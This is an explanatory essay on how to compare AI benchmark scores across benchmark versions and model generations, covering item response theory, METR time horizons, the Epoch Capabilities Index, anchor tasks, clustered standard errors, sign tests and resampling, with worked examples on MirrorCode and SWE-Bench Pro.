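Lines of code are the easiest measure to collect, but programs of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Gotree has about 16,000 lines, as does tinycc, a C compiler that is one of ProgramBench's target programs. A programmer could probably rebuild many of gotree's 40 or so commands one at a time, whereas a compiler has to handle almost any valid C program. The length of the original can also exaggerate the work involved. When *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on building software from a written specification, the models generally wrote far fewer lines than the original projects contained, especially when the originals were large.

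The time a human would need is closer to what people mean by difficulty, but estimates of it are very imprecise. Epoch AI's range for rebuilding gotree is 2 to 17 weeks, a factor of three either side of roughly six weeks. That width is about right. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of people's timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

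An error of that size matters when measuring progress. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the two ends of gotree's range differ by 13 months of progress.

The longest tasks tend to have the least reliable human completion times. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. It expects most of the longest estimates to be too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated.

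Solve rates give a measure of task difficulty without guessing how hard the tasks are for people. They are useful for linking scores if the same tasks are hard for different models, which is broadly true on ProgramBench. Yang and colleagues had to rank its 200 tasks by the share of tests passed, because none of their nine models solved any task and ranking by solve rate would have made them all look equally hard. Solve rates measure difficulty for AI models, as Epoch AI points out about its own index, so a task that is easy for models could still take a person weeks.

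### From ability and difficulty to a solve rate

Item response theory is a set of methods from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It places a student's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. For an AI model attempting a task, the simplest version is a logistic formula:

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by e, or about 2.7. The effect on the solve rate depends on where the model started:

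| Task | Before | After a gain of one unit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| Medium | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Easy | 95% | 98% | 3 points |

Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of equally hard tasks, and each of the next six releases gains one unit on the logit scale. The scores would be 5%, 13%, 28%, 51%, 74%, 89% and 96%. Someone who saw only part of this series could mistake steady progress for a breakthrough in the middle or a stall at the end.

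Inverting the formula converts a score into units by taking the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 0.85 for 70% and about −1.2 for 23%.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so their average scores climb more gradually than the score on a single task. A second number, the slope, accounts for this. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. When a model's index rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles (from 48% to 72%), but only 10 points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems (from 49% to 59%).

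A benchmark also measures most precisely when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. A reader's comment under the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* relates this to the "item information curve" of item response theory. In the simple formula, a task's information is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. That is 0.25 for a task a model solves half the time and about 0.05 for one it solves 5% of the time, so about five of the harder tasks provide as much information as one medium task.

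### The fall from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

When Scale Labs released SWE-Bench Pro, most top models scored above 70% on the older SWE-bench Verified. The best two models on Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 23.3% and 23.1%. A chart that plotted scores from both benchmarks as one series would show the best score falling by about 47 points. The models had not become worse, because models of the same generation produced both sets of scores.

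The fall from 70% to 23% measures the difference between the benchmarks. In the units of the logistic formula, Pro is about 2.1 units harder for these models, provided the two benchmarks have the same slope. Some of that gap may come from the scaffold, because Scale Labs ran Pro with SWE-Agent and the Verified scores may come from other scaffolds. We also can't tell from two nearly equal models whether the gap would be the same for a much weaker one.

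The units also help compare progress on the two benchmarks. Verified's best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 0.35 units, while Pro's rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 2.6. Verified's scores started closer to 100%, which explains part of the difference, but Pro's gain is still about seven times as large. The periods differ, and the broken tasks that OpenAI found in both benchmarks probably distort the comparison too.

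### Running the old models again

The strongest way to link two versions of a benchmark is to run the older models on the new version. Every model then attempts the same tasks, so nobody has to estimate how difficult they are.

Ding and colleagues ran 13 models on E2E-SWE's 186 tasks, running each model four times with the same scaffold and a four-hour limit. E2E-SWE is closely related to software-rebuilding benchmarks but isn't one, because the model gets a specification and no original program to run. A solution must pass all of the hidden tests to count as solved.

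| Model | Reasoning setting | Solve rate | In logistic units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 22.6% | −1.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Xhigh | 51.9% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Xhigh | 67.7% | 0.74 |

The steps are 29 and 16 points, or 1.3 and 0.7 units. The second is about half the first on either measure, so it isn't smaller just because scores are approaching 100%. The first step is less certain because Opus 4.6 ran at a lower reasoning setting. When Ding and colleagues varied the setting for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, every increase up to xhigh improved the solve rate, so some of the 29 points may come from the higher setting.

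A rerun requires the old model to be available and to behave as it did before, which is often not the case. When METR revised the tasks it uses to measure how long a job AI models can complete, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Companies had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold, and some models had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend.

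METR ran an early version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI retired the models. Other benchmark developers could run each outgoing model on a draft of the next version of their benchmark while the model is still available.

Cost is the other obstacle. If every run on MirrorCode's leaderboard cost as much as Opus 4.7's $251 rebuild of gotree, one model's 90 runs would cost about $23,000. An older model can cost more. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, so the 90 runs would cost about $68,000 with Opus 4.1.

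### What changed when METR revised its tasks

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. For its January 2026 revision, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different evaluation software. Models that had not changed at all received new values:

| Model | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
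| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (4 h 49 min) | 320 minutes (5 h 20 min) | +11% |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 2.1-fold on the old suite and 1.5-fold on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's value from the old suite with Opus 4.5's from the new one would give 2.3-fold growth, which is more than on either suite alone.

METR also ran the old tasks in the new software to test how much of the change came from the software. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes, then rose to 320 with the new tasks. So the new software seems to have lowered the horizon by 7% and the new tasks to have raised it by 19%, although random variation between runs affects both figures.

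The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says this slightly changes the quantity it is estimating.

For the longer period since 2019, METR found a doubling time of 196 days with both suites. This match is limited evidence that the suites produce the same trend, because METR had no new values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used the old ones in both calculations. The earliest points strongly affect the slope of a trend line.

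About a month later, METR's values changed again without a single new run. METR uses a version of the logistic formula in which human time takes the place of difficulty:

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had included a penalty that made the curves slightly too flat. A leading model succeeds at most of the suite, so its 50% point lies near the longest tasks, where data is scarce. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty in March 2026 cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

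Comparing a time horizon from before the fix with one from after it also mixes versions. METR's post-fix estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes, 2.2 times its pre-fix estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. If the fix lowered Opus 4.5's estimate by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the ratio between the two post-fix estimates would be 2.8.

Curve-fitting can lower a model's estimated time horizon even when its results improve. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than its real performance, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on short tasks to fit, the curve became steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. This supports the view of one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), that many readers overstate the precision of these measurements.

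### Comparing on anchor tasks

When old models are no longer available, the next best option is to compare models on anchor tasks, which developers keep unchanged between versions. METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and altered 53, leaving 102 unchanged, which make up 45% of the new suite. For another 13, it revised only the human time, so the models still faced the same problems.

Here is an invented example, in which each version has 100 tasks and 40 of them are anchors:

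| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on its own version | 50% | 55% |
| Anchor tasks solved | 20 of 40 (50%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

The published scores rose by 5 points, but the gain was 30 points on the tasks both models attempted. The logistic formula can also be used to estimate the older model's score on the new version. The increase from 50% to 80% on the anchors equals 1.39 units. The newer model's 55% on the new version converts to 0.20 units, and subtracting 1.39 gives −1.19, or a score of about 23%. The estimated gain on the new version is therefore 32 points.

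This assumes that the gap between the two models, in units, is the same on the anchors as on all the new tasks. Developers can make that more likely by choosing anchors that cover the full range of difficulty and all the main kinds of program. Anchors that both models always solve, or never solve, provide almost no information.

Leaked anchors are a bigger danger, since these tasks have been around the longest. Suppose the newer model had solved four of the 32 anchors it got right from memory. Without those four, it would have scored 28 of 40 on the anchors and 51 of 100 overall. The same calculation then puts the older model at 31% and the gain at 20 points, so the leak would have inflated the gain to 32 points.

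METR checked for this kind of problem by recalculating time horizons without the 34 public tasks. Most models' time horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a handful of machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had never solved.

Either leakage or real skill would explain this. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR says Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation tasks like those in RE-Bench. It suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. A comparison that uses anchors should report results with and without the public anchors, especially if the two results differ this much.

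MirrorCode's paper and leaderboard share fifteen programs, but these are not quite anchor tasks, because the limits on each run changed. Someone with records of the runs could approximate anchor tasks by taking the Medium programs in the languages that both configurations used. They would count a leaderboard run as solved only if it finished within the paper's limit of 1 billion tokens, and exclude any of the paper's runs that took longer than the leaderboard's seven days. This would remove most of the known differences, unless information about the larger budget changed how the models worked.

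### Fitting one scale to the results of every task

If there are too few anchors, a statistical fit can estimate every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. The data is a grid that records whether each model solved each task it attempted. The software adjusts the abilities and difficulties until the solve probabilities from the logistic formula match the recorded results as closely as possible. Not every model has to attempt every task.

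Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* is a grid of results, by subject and task, for a benchmark of fixing software in eight programming languages. It covers 82 subjects, mostly combinations of a model and a scaffold, and 2,078 tasks, but only 33% of the cells contain a result. The raw averages are hard to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 57% with one scaffold, while the much later GPT-5.2 averages 39% with another, probably because they attempted different tasks, though the scaffolds may also matter. A fit could correct for task difficulty, but it would still attribute any effect of the scaffold to the model.

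The method works only if some models attempt tasks from both versions or some tasks appear in both. Suppose older models attempted only the old tasks and newer models only the new ones. Adding five units to every new model's ability and every new task's difficulty would then leave all the predictions unchanged, so it would be impossible to tell from the data whether the newer models were better or their tasks easier.

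Tasks that no model has solved are also hard to place on the scale, because the results show only that they are too difficult for the models tested. Their estimated difficulty depends on assumptions built into the fit, and it can change a lot once a model solves a few of them.

The simple formula also gives each model a single ability, although models have different strengths. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted one scale to many benchmarks and looked for scores that did not match it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, and Gemini models scored higher.

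If the new version of a benchmark contains more tasks that suit one company's models, the fit will count some of that advantage as general progress. One check is to estimate task difficulties separately using each company's models, then exclude from the link any task that is much easier for one company's models than for the rest. ProgramBench's consistent ranking of tasks suggests that few would need to be excluded. But when Yang and colleagues made models avoid the original program's language, the GPT models improved and two Claude models got worse, so a change in conditions can favor one company's models even if the programs stay the same.

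METR's approach needs no overlap between old and new models, because it bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans instead of estimating it from the models' results. However, errors in those human times affect the time horizons. METR's rough correction suggests that leading models' time horizons should be about 30% lower, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

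The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the logistic formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, from school-level mathematics to MirrorCode. As benchmarks reach their ceilings, harder ones replace them, and models with scores on both link the two. These links can be sparse. The version that Ho and colleagues described had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total.

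Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales scores on benchmarks with a known share of faulty problems, so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. For example, it found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. With 57% of the problems sound, a score of 30% would become about 53%. This assumes that models never pass a faulty problem, but OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench showed that they can.

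Epoch AI also takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across reasoning settings. The index therefore compares models at their best tested setting, and newer models may have been tested at more settings.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models' values are meaningful. When the index began, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI warns that new data can shift a model's value even if the model's own scores have not changed. Both values in a comparison should therefore come from the same edition. New benchmarks are a likely cause of these shifts. Ho and colleagues think the fit tends to overestimate a new benchmark's difficulty at first, because few models have done well on it.

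A more basic limitation is that the index doesn't measure software rebuilding specifically. MirrorCode is one of its 59 benchmarks, and ProgramBench isn't included. A model needs only four suitable scores to get a value, and none has to involve rebuilding a program. A company could therefore raise a model's index value by making the model better at mathematics but no better at copying gotree. A model could also be good at rebuilding software and get a low value, since Epoch AI acknowledges that this can happen to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field.

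Epoch AI publishes a software engineering version of its general index, but it can't show whether software engineering has improved faster than other abilities over the long term, because Epoch AI scales the results to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this version keeps the benchmark difficulties from the general index and recalculates each model's ability from its software scores alone. A model needs scores on at least two software benchmarks to be included. The results can show a sudden jump by one model, or one company's models moving ahead of what their general ability would predict.

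Benchmarks that seem closely related can be poor substitutes for one another. Ho and colleagues tested how well different scores predicted METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks. Their combined scale accounted for 85% of the variation between models, but SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, predicted the time horizons worse than guessing the average for every model.

Epoch AI provides curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. A reader could use one to estimate the score of a model that hasn't been run on MirrorCode, but the estimate assumes that skill at rebuilding software keeps pace with general ability, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. The curve is more useful for models that have a MirrorCode score. If older models score about what their index values predict and newer ones score well above it, skill at rebuilding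 software has probably improved faster than general ability. Anyone making this comparison should first refit the index without MirrorCode, because otherwise the scores being tested would have helped set the predictions.

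## Calculating the jump and its uncertainty

Even when two scores cover the same tasks, the jump between them depends on which older model is the baseline. MirrorCode's 26-point gain starts from "about 30%" for the leading models of a year earlier, but neither Clark nor The Decoder names those models.

### Choosing the baseline

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are the most likely candidates, but neither quite fits the description "a year ago". In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) dates GPT-5's release to August 2025, less than eleven months before MirrorCode's June announcement. Clark reports that Anthropic was using Opus 4.1 in a robotics experiment that August. Either Epoch AI used "a year ago" loosely or it had earlier models in mind.

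A rate of progress should be calculated from the release dates of both models, not the date of the announcement. A table of scores on Scale Labs' SWE-Bench Pro dates Opus 4.7 to 16 April 2026, a little over eight months after GPT-5. A gain of 26 points over that interval is an annual rate of about 38 points, compared with 26 if the gain had taken a full year.

The same table includes a misleading baseline. It lists GPT-5 Pro, dated August 2025, at 57.7%, but according to a note, that score is inferred from GPT-5.4, which was released seven months later. Measured against it, GPT-5.5's 58.6% would be a gain for OpenAI of only 0.9 points in eight months, but GPT-5 scored 23.3% when Scale Labs launched the benchmark.

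The choice of baseline also depends on what the reader wants to know. Comparing the best old model with the best new one shows how much the top score has risen, regardless of which company holds it, while comparing successive models from one developer shows how much that developer has improved. If GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both scored about 30% on MirrorCode, OpenAI gained 14 points with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic gained 26 with Opus 4.7.

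Someone paying for the work may prefer to compare models of equal price. On Senior SWE-Bench, a software benchmark run by Snorkel AI (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored about 4 points higher than Opus 4.8, and its output tokens cost about half as much ($1.80 on average, against $3.43).

Comparing the best model from each generation also slightly favors the generation with more models on the leaderboard, because the top score in any group is partly luck. If three equally good models each have a chance error of about 5 points, the highest of their scores will on average be about 4 points too high. With ten models, it will be about 8 points too high.

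### Ninety runs on fifteen programs

Each model's score on MirrorCode's leaderboard comes from 90 runs. Suppose each run were an independent test, like a toss of a coin. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, would then be:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of runs)

The standard error for Claude Fable 5's reported 64% is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 90), or 5.1 points. The true value lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time.

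The 90 runs cover only 15 programs, with six runs each, and runs on the same program tend to succeed or fail together. In the MirrorCode results that Clark quotes, eight of the 25 programs never had a perfect run by any model. The three newer models' scores average 44%. If every run independently had that chance of success, all six runs on a program would fail only 3% of the time, and we would expect fewer than one of the 25 programs to remain unsolved. Successes also cluster by program. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for example, each produced good copies of gotree in several languages.

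In the extreme case, all six runs on a program have the same result, so five of them add no information. The leaderboard then has 15 independent results, and the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 15), or 12.4 points. The 95% range around Fable 5's score would be about 40% to 88%.

The true uncertainty is probably between the two extremes. It depends on the correlation between runs on the same program, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree.

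| Correlation between runs | Equivalent number of independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 5.1 points |
| 0.5 | 26 | 9.5 points |
| 0.8 | 18 | 11.3 points |
| 1 | 15 | 12.4 points |

Extra runs barely reduce the standard error if the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.8, even unlimited runs would reduce it only from 11.3 points to 11.1, while doubling the number of programs would reduce it to 8.0.

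A clustered standard error treats each program as one observation, so anyone with the results for each program can calculate it without guessing the correlation. It equals the standard deviation of the model's solve rates on the 15 programs, divided by √15.

For example, suppose a model solves eight programs in all six runs, one program in four runs, two programs in three runs, and the remaining four never. It succeeds in 58 of 90 runs, or 64%. The standard deviation of the program rates is 44 points, so the clustered standard error is 11.4 points. Treating the 90 runs as independent would give 5.0 points.

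Epoch AI draws error bars of one standard error in each direction on its leaderboard page, but does not say whether it calculates the error from programs or from runs. The length of the bars should indicate which. At a score of 64%, a bar of about 5 points each way would mean that Epoch AI treated the runs as independent, while 11 or 12 points would mean that it used programs. Either bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who wants a 95% range would need to double its length.

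### Comparing the models program by program

The difference between two models' scores can be fairly clear even when each score is very uncertain, because both models attempted the same programs. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually easy programs, both scores will be too high, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that error.

A paired comparison makes use of this. The reader subtracts the older model's solve rate from the newer model's on each program, then averages the differences. Here is an invented example with five programs and six runs on each:

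| Program | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 points |
| B | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | +50 points |
| C | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | +67 points |
| D | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | +50 points |
| E | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 points |
| Average | 33% | 67% | +33 points |

Treating the two averages as unrelated gives the 33-point gain a standard error of 27 points. Calculating the standard error from the last column gives 14 points. The first is larger because it includes the difference in difficulty between programs A and E as uncertainty about the models.

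Overlapping error bars are therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. A paired comparison may still find a clear difference.

### The sign test

With so few programs, a count can be as useful as a standard error. On MirrorCode's 25 programs, Opus 4.7's 56% is 14 programs, and "about 30%" is probably 7 or 8. If a single older model solved eight, and Opus 4.7 solved the same eight and six more, the jump would be six programs.

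The sign test uses only the six programs on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any one of those programs. The chance that the newer model would do better on all six is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The test doubles this to 1 in 32 because it also counts the equally extreme result in which the older model does better on all six. The p-value is therefore about 0.03, below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

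One program going the other way is enough to change the verdict. With six programs gained and one lost, the p-value is 0.125. Even if the newer model gained a seventh program to make up for the loss, the p-value would be 0.07. All the patterns below produce the same scores, 32% and 56%:

| Programs gained | Programs lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
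| 9 | 3 | 0.15 |

The published averages don't show which row applies. Losses might be rare between successive models from one company and more common between models from different companies, but counting them is better than assuming this.

Models with equal scores can solve quite different tasks. In Snorkel AI's results, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks. All three solved 13 of the same tasks, and at least one model solved 55. Exactly one model therefore solved 24 tasks, and exactly two solved 18. On average, the outcomes for a pair of these models differed on 28 tasks, with each model solving 14 that the other did not.

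Snorkel AI writes that the three models "stand alone" because they score more than four points above Opus 4.8, which is at 30.5%. The percentages fit a benchmark of 95 tasks, of which Opus 4.8 solved 29, so the lead is four tasks. Even if one of the leaders solved every task that Opus 4.8 did and four more, the p-value would be 0.125. If it solved 16 tasks that Opus 4.8 missed and missed 12 that Opus 4.8 solved, which is closer to how the leaders differ from one another, the p-value would be about 0.57. The lead may be real, but this evidence is too weak to show that the three models stand alone.

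The sign test can't produce a p-value below 0.05 from fewer than six differences. If six of the leaderboard's 15 programs went from never solved to always solved, the solve rate would rise by 40 percentage points. The test also doesn't account for the size of each change, so a rise from one success in six attempts to two counts as much as a rise from none to six.

### Resampling by program

The sign test gives a probability but no range for the gain. Resampling, also known as bootstrapping, gives a range. A computer picks one of the 25 programs at random, records both models' results on it, returns it to the pool, and repeats this until it has made 25 picks. Some programs will appear more than once and others not at all. The computer calculates the average gain for this new set, then repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these average gains is the range.

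With six programs gained and none lost, the average gain is 24 points and the range is 8 to 40. A 24-point difference between two sets of scores is therefore consistent with anything from a slight improvement to a very large one.

Resampling has to draw whole programs, keeping all of a program's runs together for both models. Drawing the runs separately would treat them as independent and make the uncertainty range too narrow. Because MirrorCode's developers decided how many programs of each size to include, it also makes sense to resample the Small programs separately from the larger ones.

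Resampling tends to give too narrow a range when there are few programs. If the older model did not outperform the newer one on any of the original programs, it cannot do so in any of the 10,000 resampled sets, so the range cannot extend below zero. A newer model that gained three programs out of 25 and lost none would therefore get a range with no negative values, even though its p-value on the sign test would be 0.25.

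### Better on these programs or better in general

A claim that the newer model is better could mean that it would do better again if Epoch AI repeated all the runs on the same programs. It could also mean that the model would do better on other programs of the same kind, which takes much more evidence to show.

Suppose the newer model solves one of the leaderboard's programs in all six runs, the older model fails it in all six, and their results on the other 14 are identical. The newer model's score is then 6.7 points higher. If the two models were equally good at that program, six successes and six failures would split completely by model only about 0.2% of the time. The newer model is therefore almost certainly better at that program, and so on this set of 15. But a sign test across programs has only one difference to work with and gives a p-value of 1, so the result is almost no evidence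 about how the models would compare on other programs.

For the first claim, the only uncertainty is run-to-run variation, which more runs reduce. In the earlier example of a model with 58 successes in 90 runs, 12 of the 15 programs had the same result every time. Only the other three varied, so the standard error for this fixed set of programs is about 2.5 points. For the second claim, the standard error is the clustered figure of 11.4 points, and only adding more programs reduces it substantially.

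The clustered standard error still assumes that the 15 programs resemble a random sample of the programs a reader cares about, but Epoch AI and METR chose command-line programs whose output a computer can compare exactly. No standard error accounts for the possibility that the newer model has improved less on software with a graphical interface, or on programs unlikely to be chosen for a benchmark.

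### Points, ratios and log-odds

The rise from 30% to 56% is a gain of 26 percentage points, or about 1.1 in log-odds, the units of the logistic formula. It nearly doubles the solve rate and cuts the failure rate by 37%. All these descriptions are correct, but they can give very different impressions when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

| Change in score | Points | Solve rate multiplied by | Failure rate multiplied by | Log-odds |
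|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1.5% | +1 | 3.0 | 0.99 | +1.1 |
| 30% to 56% | +26 | 1.9 | 0.63 | +1.1 |
| 95% to 98.3% | +3.3 | 1.03 | 0.34 | +1.1 |

Measuring the jump in percentage points makes changes near 0% and 100% look small. A model that goes from 95% to 98.3% has eliminated about two-thirds of its failures, which a user would probably notice, but the change looks almost flat on a chart.

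Ratios exaggerate changes near zero. On ProgramBench, a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% triples the solve rate but adds only two solved tasks out of 200. The ratio is undefined for a rise from zero. Near 100%, ratios understate changes, because a model that starts at 95% can improve its solve rate by a factor of at most about 1.05.

Log-odds treat the two ends of the scale alike, which makes them the best of these measures for comparing gains from different starting points, but a single task near either end can change them a lot. On a benchmark of 25 programs, going from 12 solved to 13 adds 0.16 units, going from 23 to 24 adds 0.74, and going from 24 to 25 adds an infinite amount. Statisticians often avoid the infinity by adding half a success and half a failure to each count. With that adjustment, going from none of ProgramBench's 200 tasks to one is a gain of 1.1 units, the same as MirrorCode's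 rise from 30% to 56%, though hardly anyone would consider the two results equally impressive.

A single comparison is clearest in percentage points and a count of programs. "Nearly doubled" is riskier, partly because the baseline is so approximate. If "about 30%" means seven programs, the solve rate exactly doubled; if eight, it rose 1.75-fold.

### Why two scores are not a trend

Two scores can fit many different trends equally well. If the rise from 30% to 56% took a year, adding another 26 points would predict 82% for the next year. Adding another 1.1 in log-odds would predict 79%, and multiplying by the same ratio would predict 105%, which is impossible. A third score, from a model released between the two, would provide the first evidence for choosing among these methods.

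METR's time horizons show how misleading a growth rate based on two results can be. Lee notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. Doubling every two months would mean a 64-fold increase in a year, but METR's longer series, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, implies roughly a sevenfold increase.

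The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its lower end was below GPT-5.2's estimate. David Rein of METR, who also helped develop MirrorCode, warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

### A model results statement

The published MirrorCode scores are enough to calculate a rough interval for the June claim. If the 25 programs are treated as independent and the two scores as unpaired, the standard error of the difference is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 25 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 25), or 13.5 points, and the 95% interval is about 0 to 52 points. A paired calculation would probably give a narrower interval, but it requires the older models' results on each program.

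A careful statement of the claim could read as follows, with "not given" marking anything missing from Epoch AI's announcement and the press accounts of it:

On all 25 MirrorCode programs (paper configuration, up to six languages), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56%, passing every test. Runs had no time limit and a budget of 1 billion tokens, except on Large programs. The reasoning setting is not given. Epoch AI puts leading models from a year earlier at about 30%, but their names, release dates and budgets are not given, nor is whether Epoch AI ran them or estimated their scores. The gain is about 26 points, with an approximate 95% interval of 0 to 52 points, calculated from the two scores without pairing. The paired difference is not given. Memorised source code may have raised either score.
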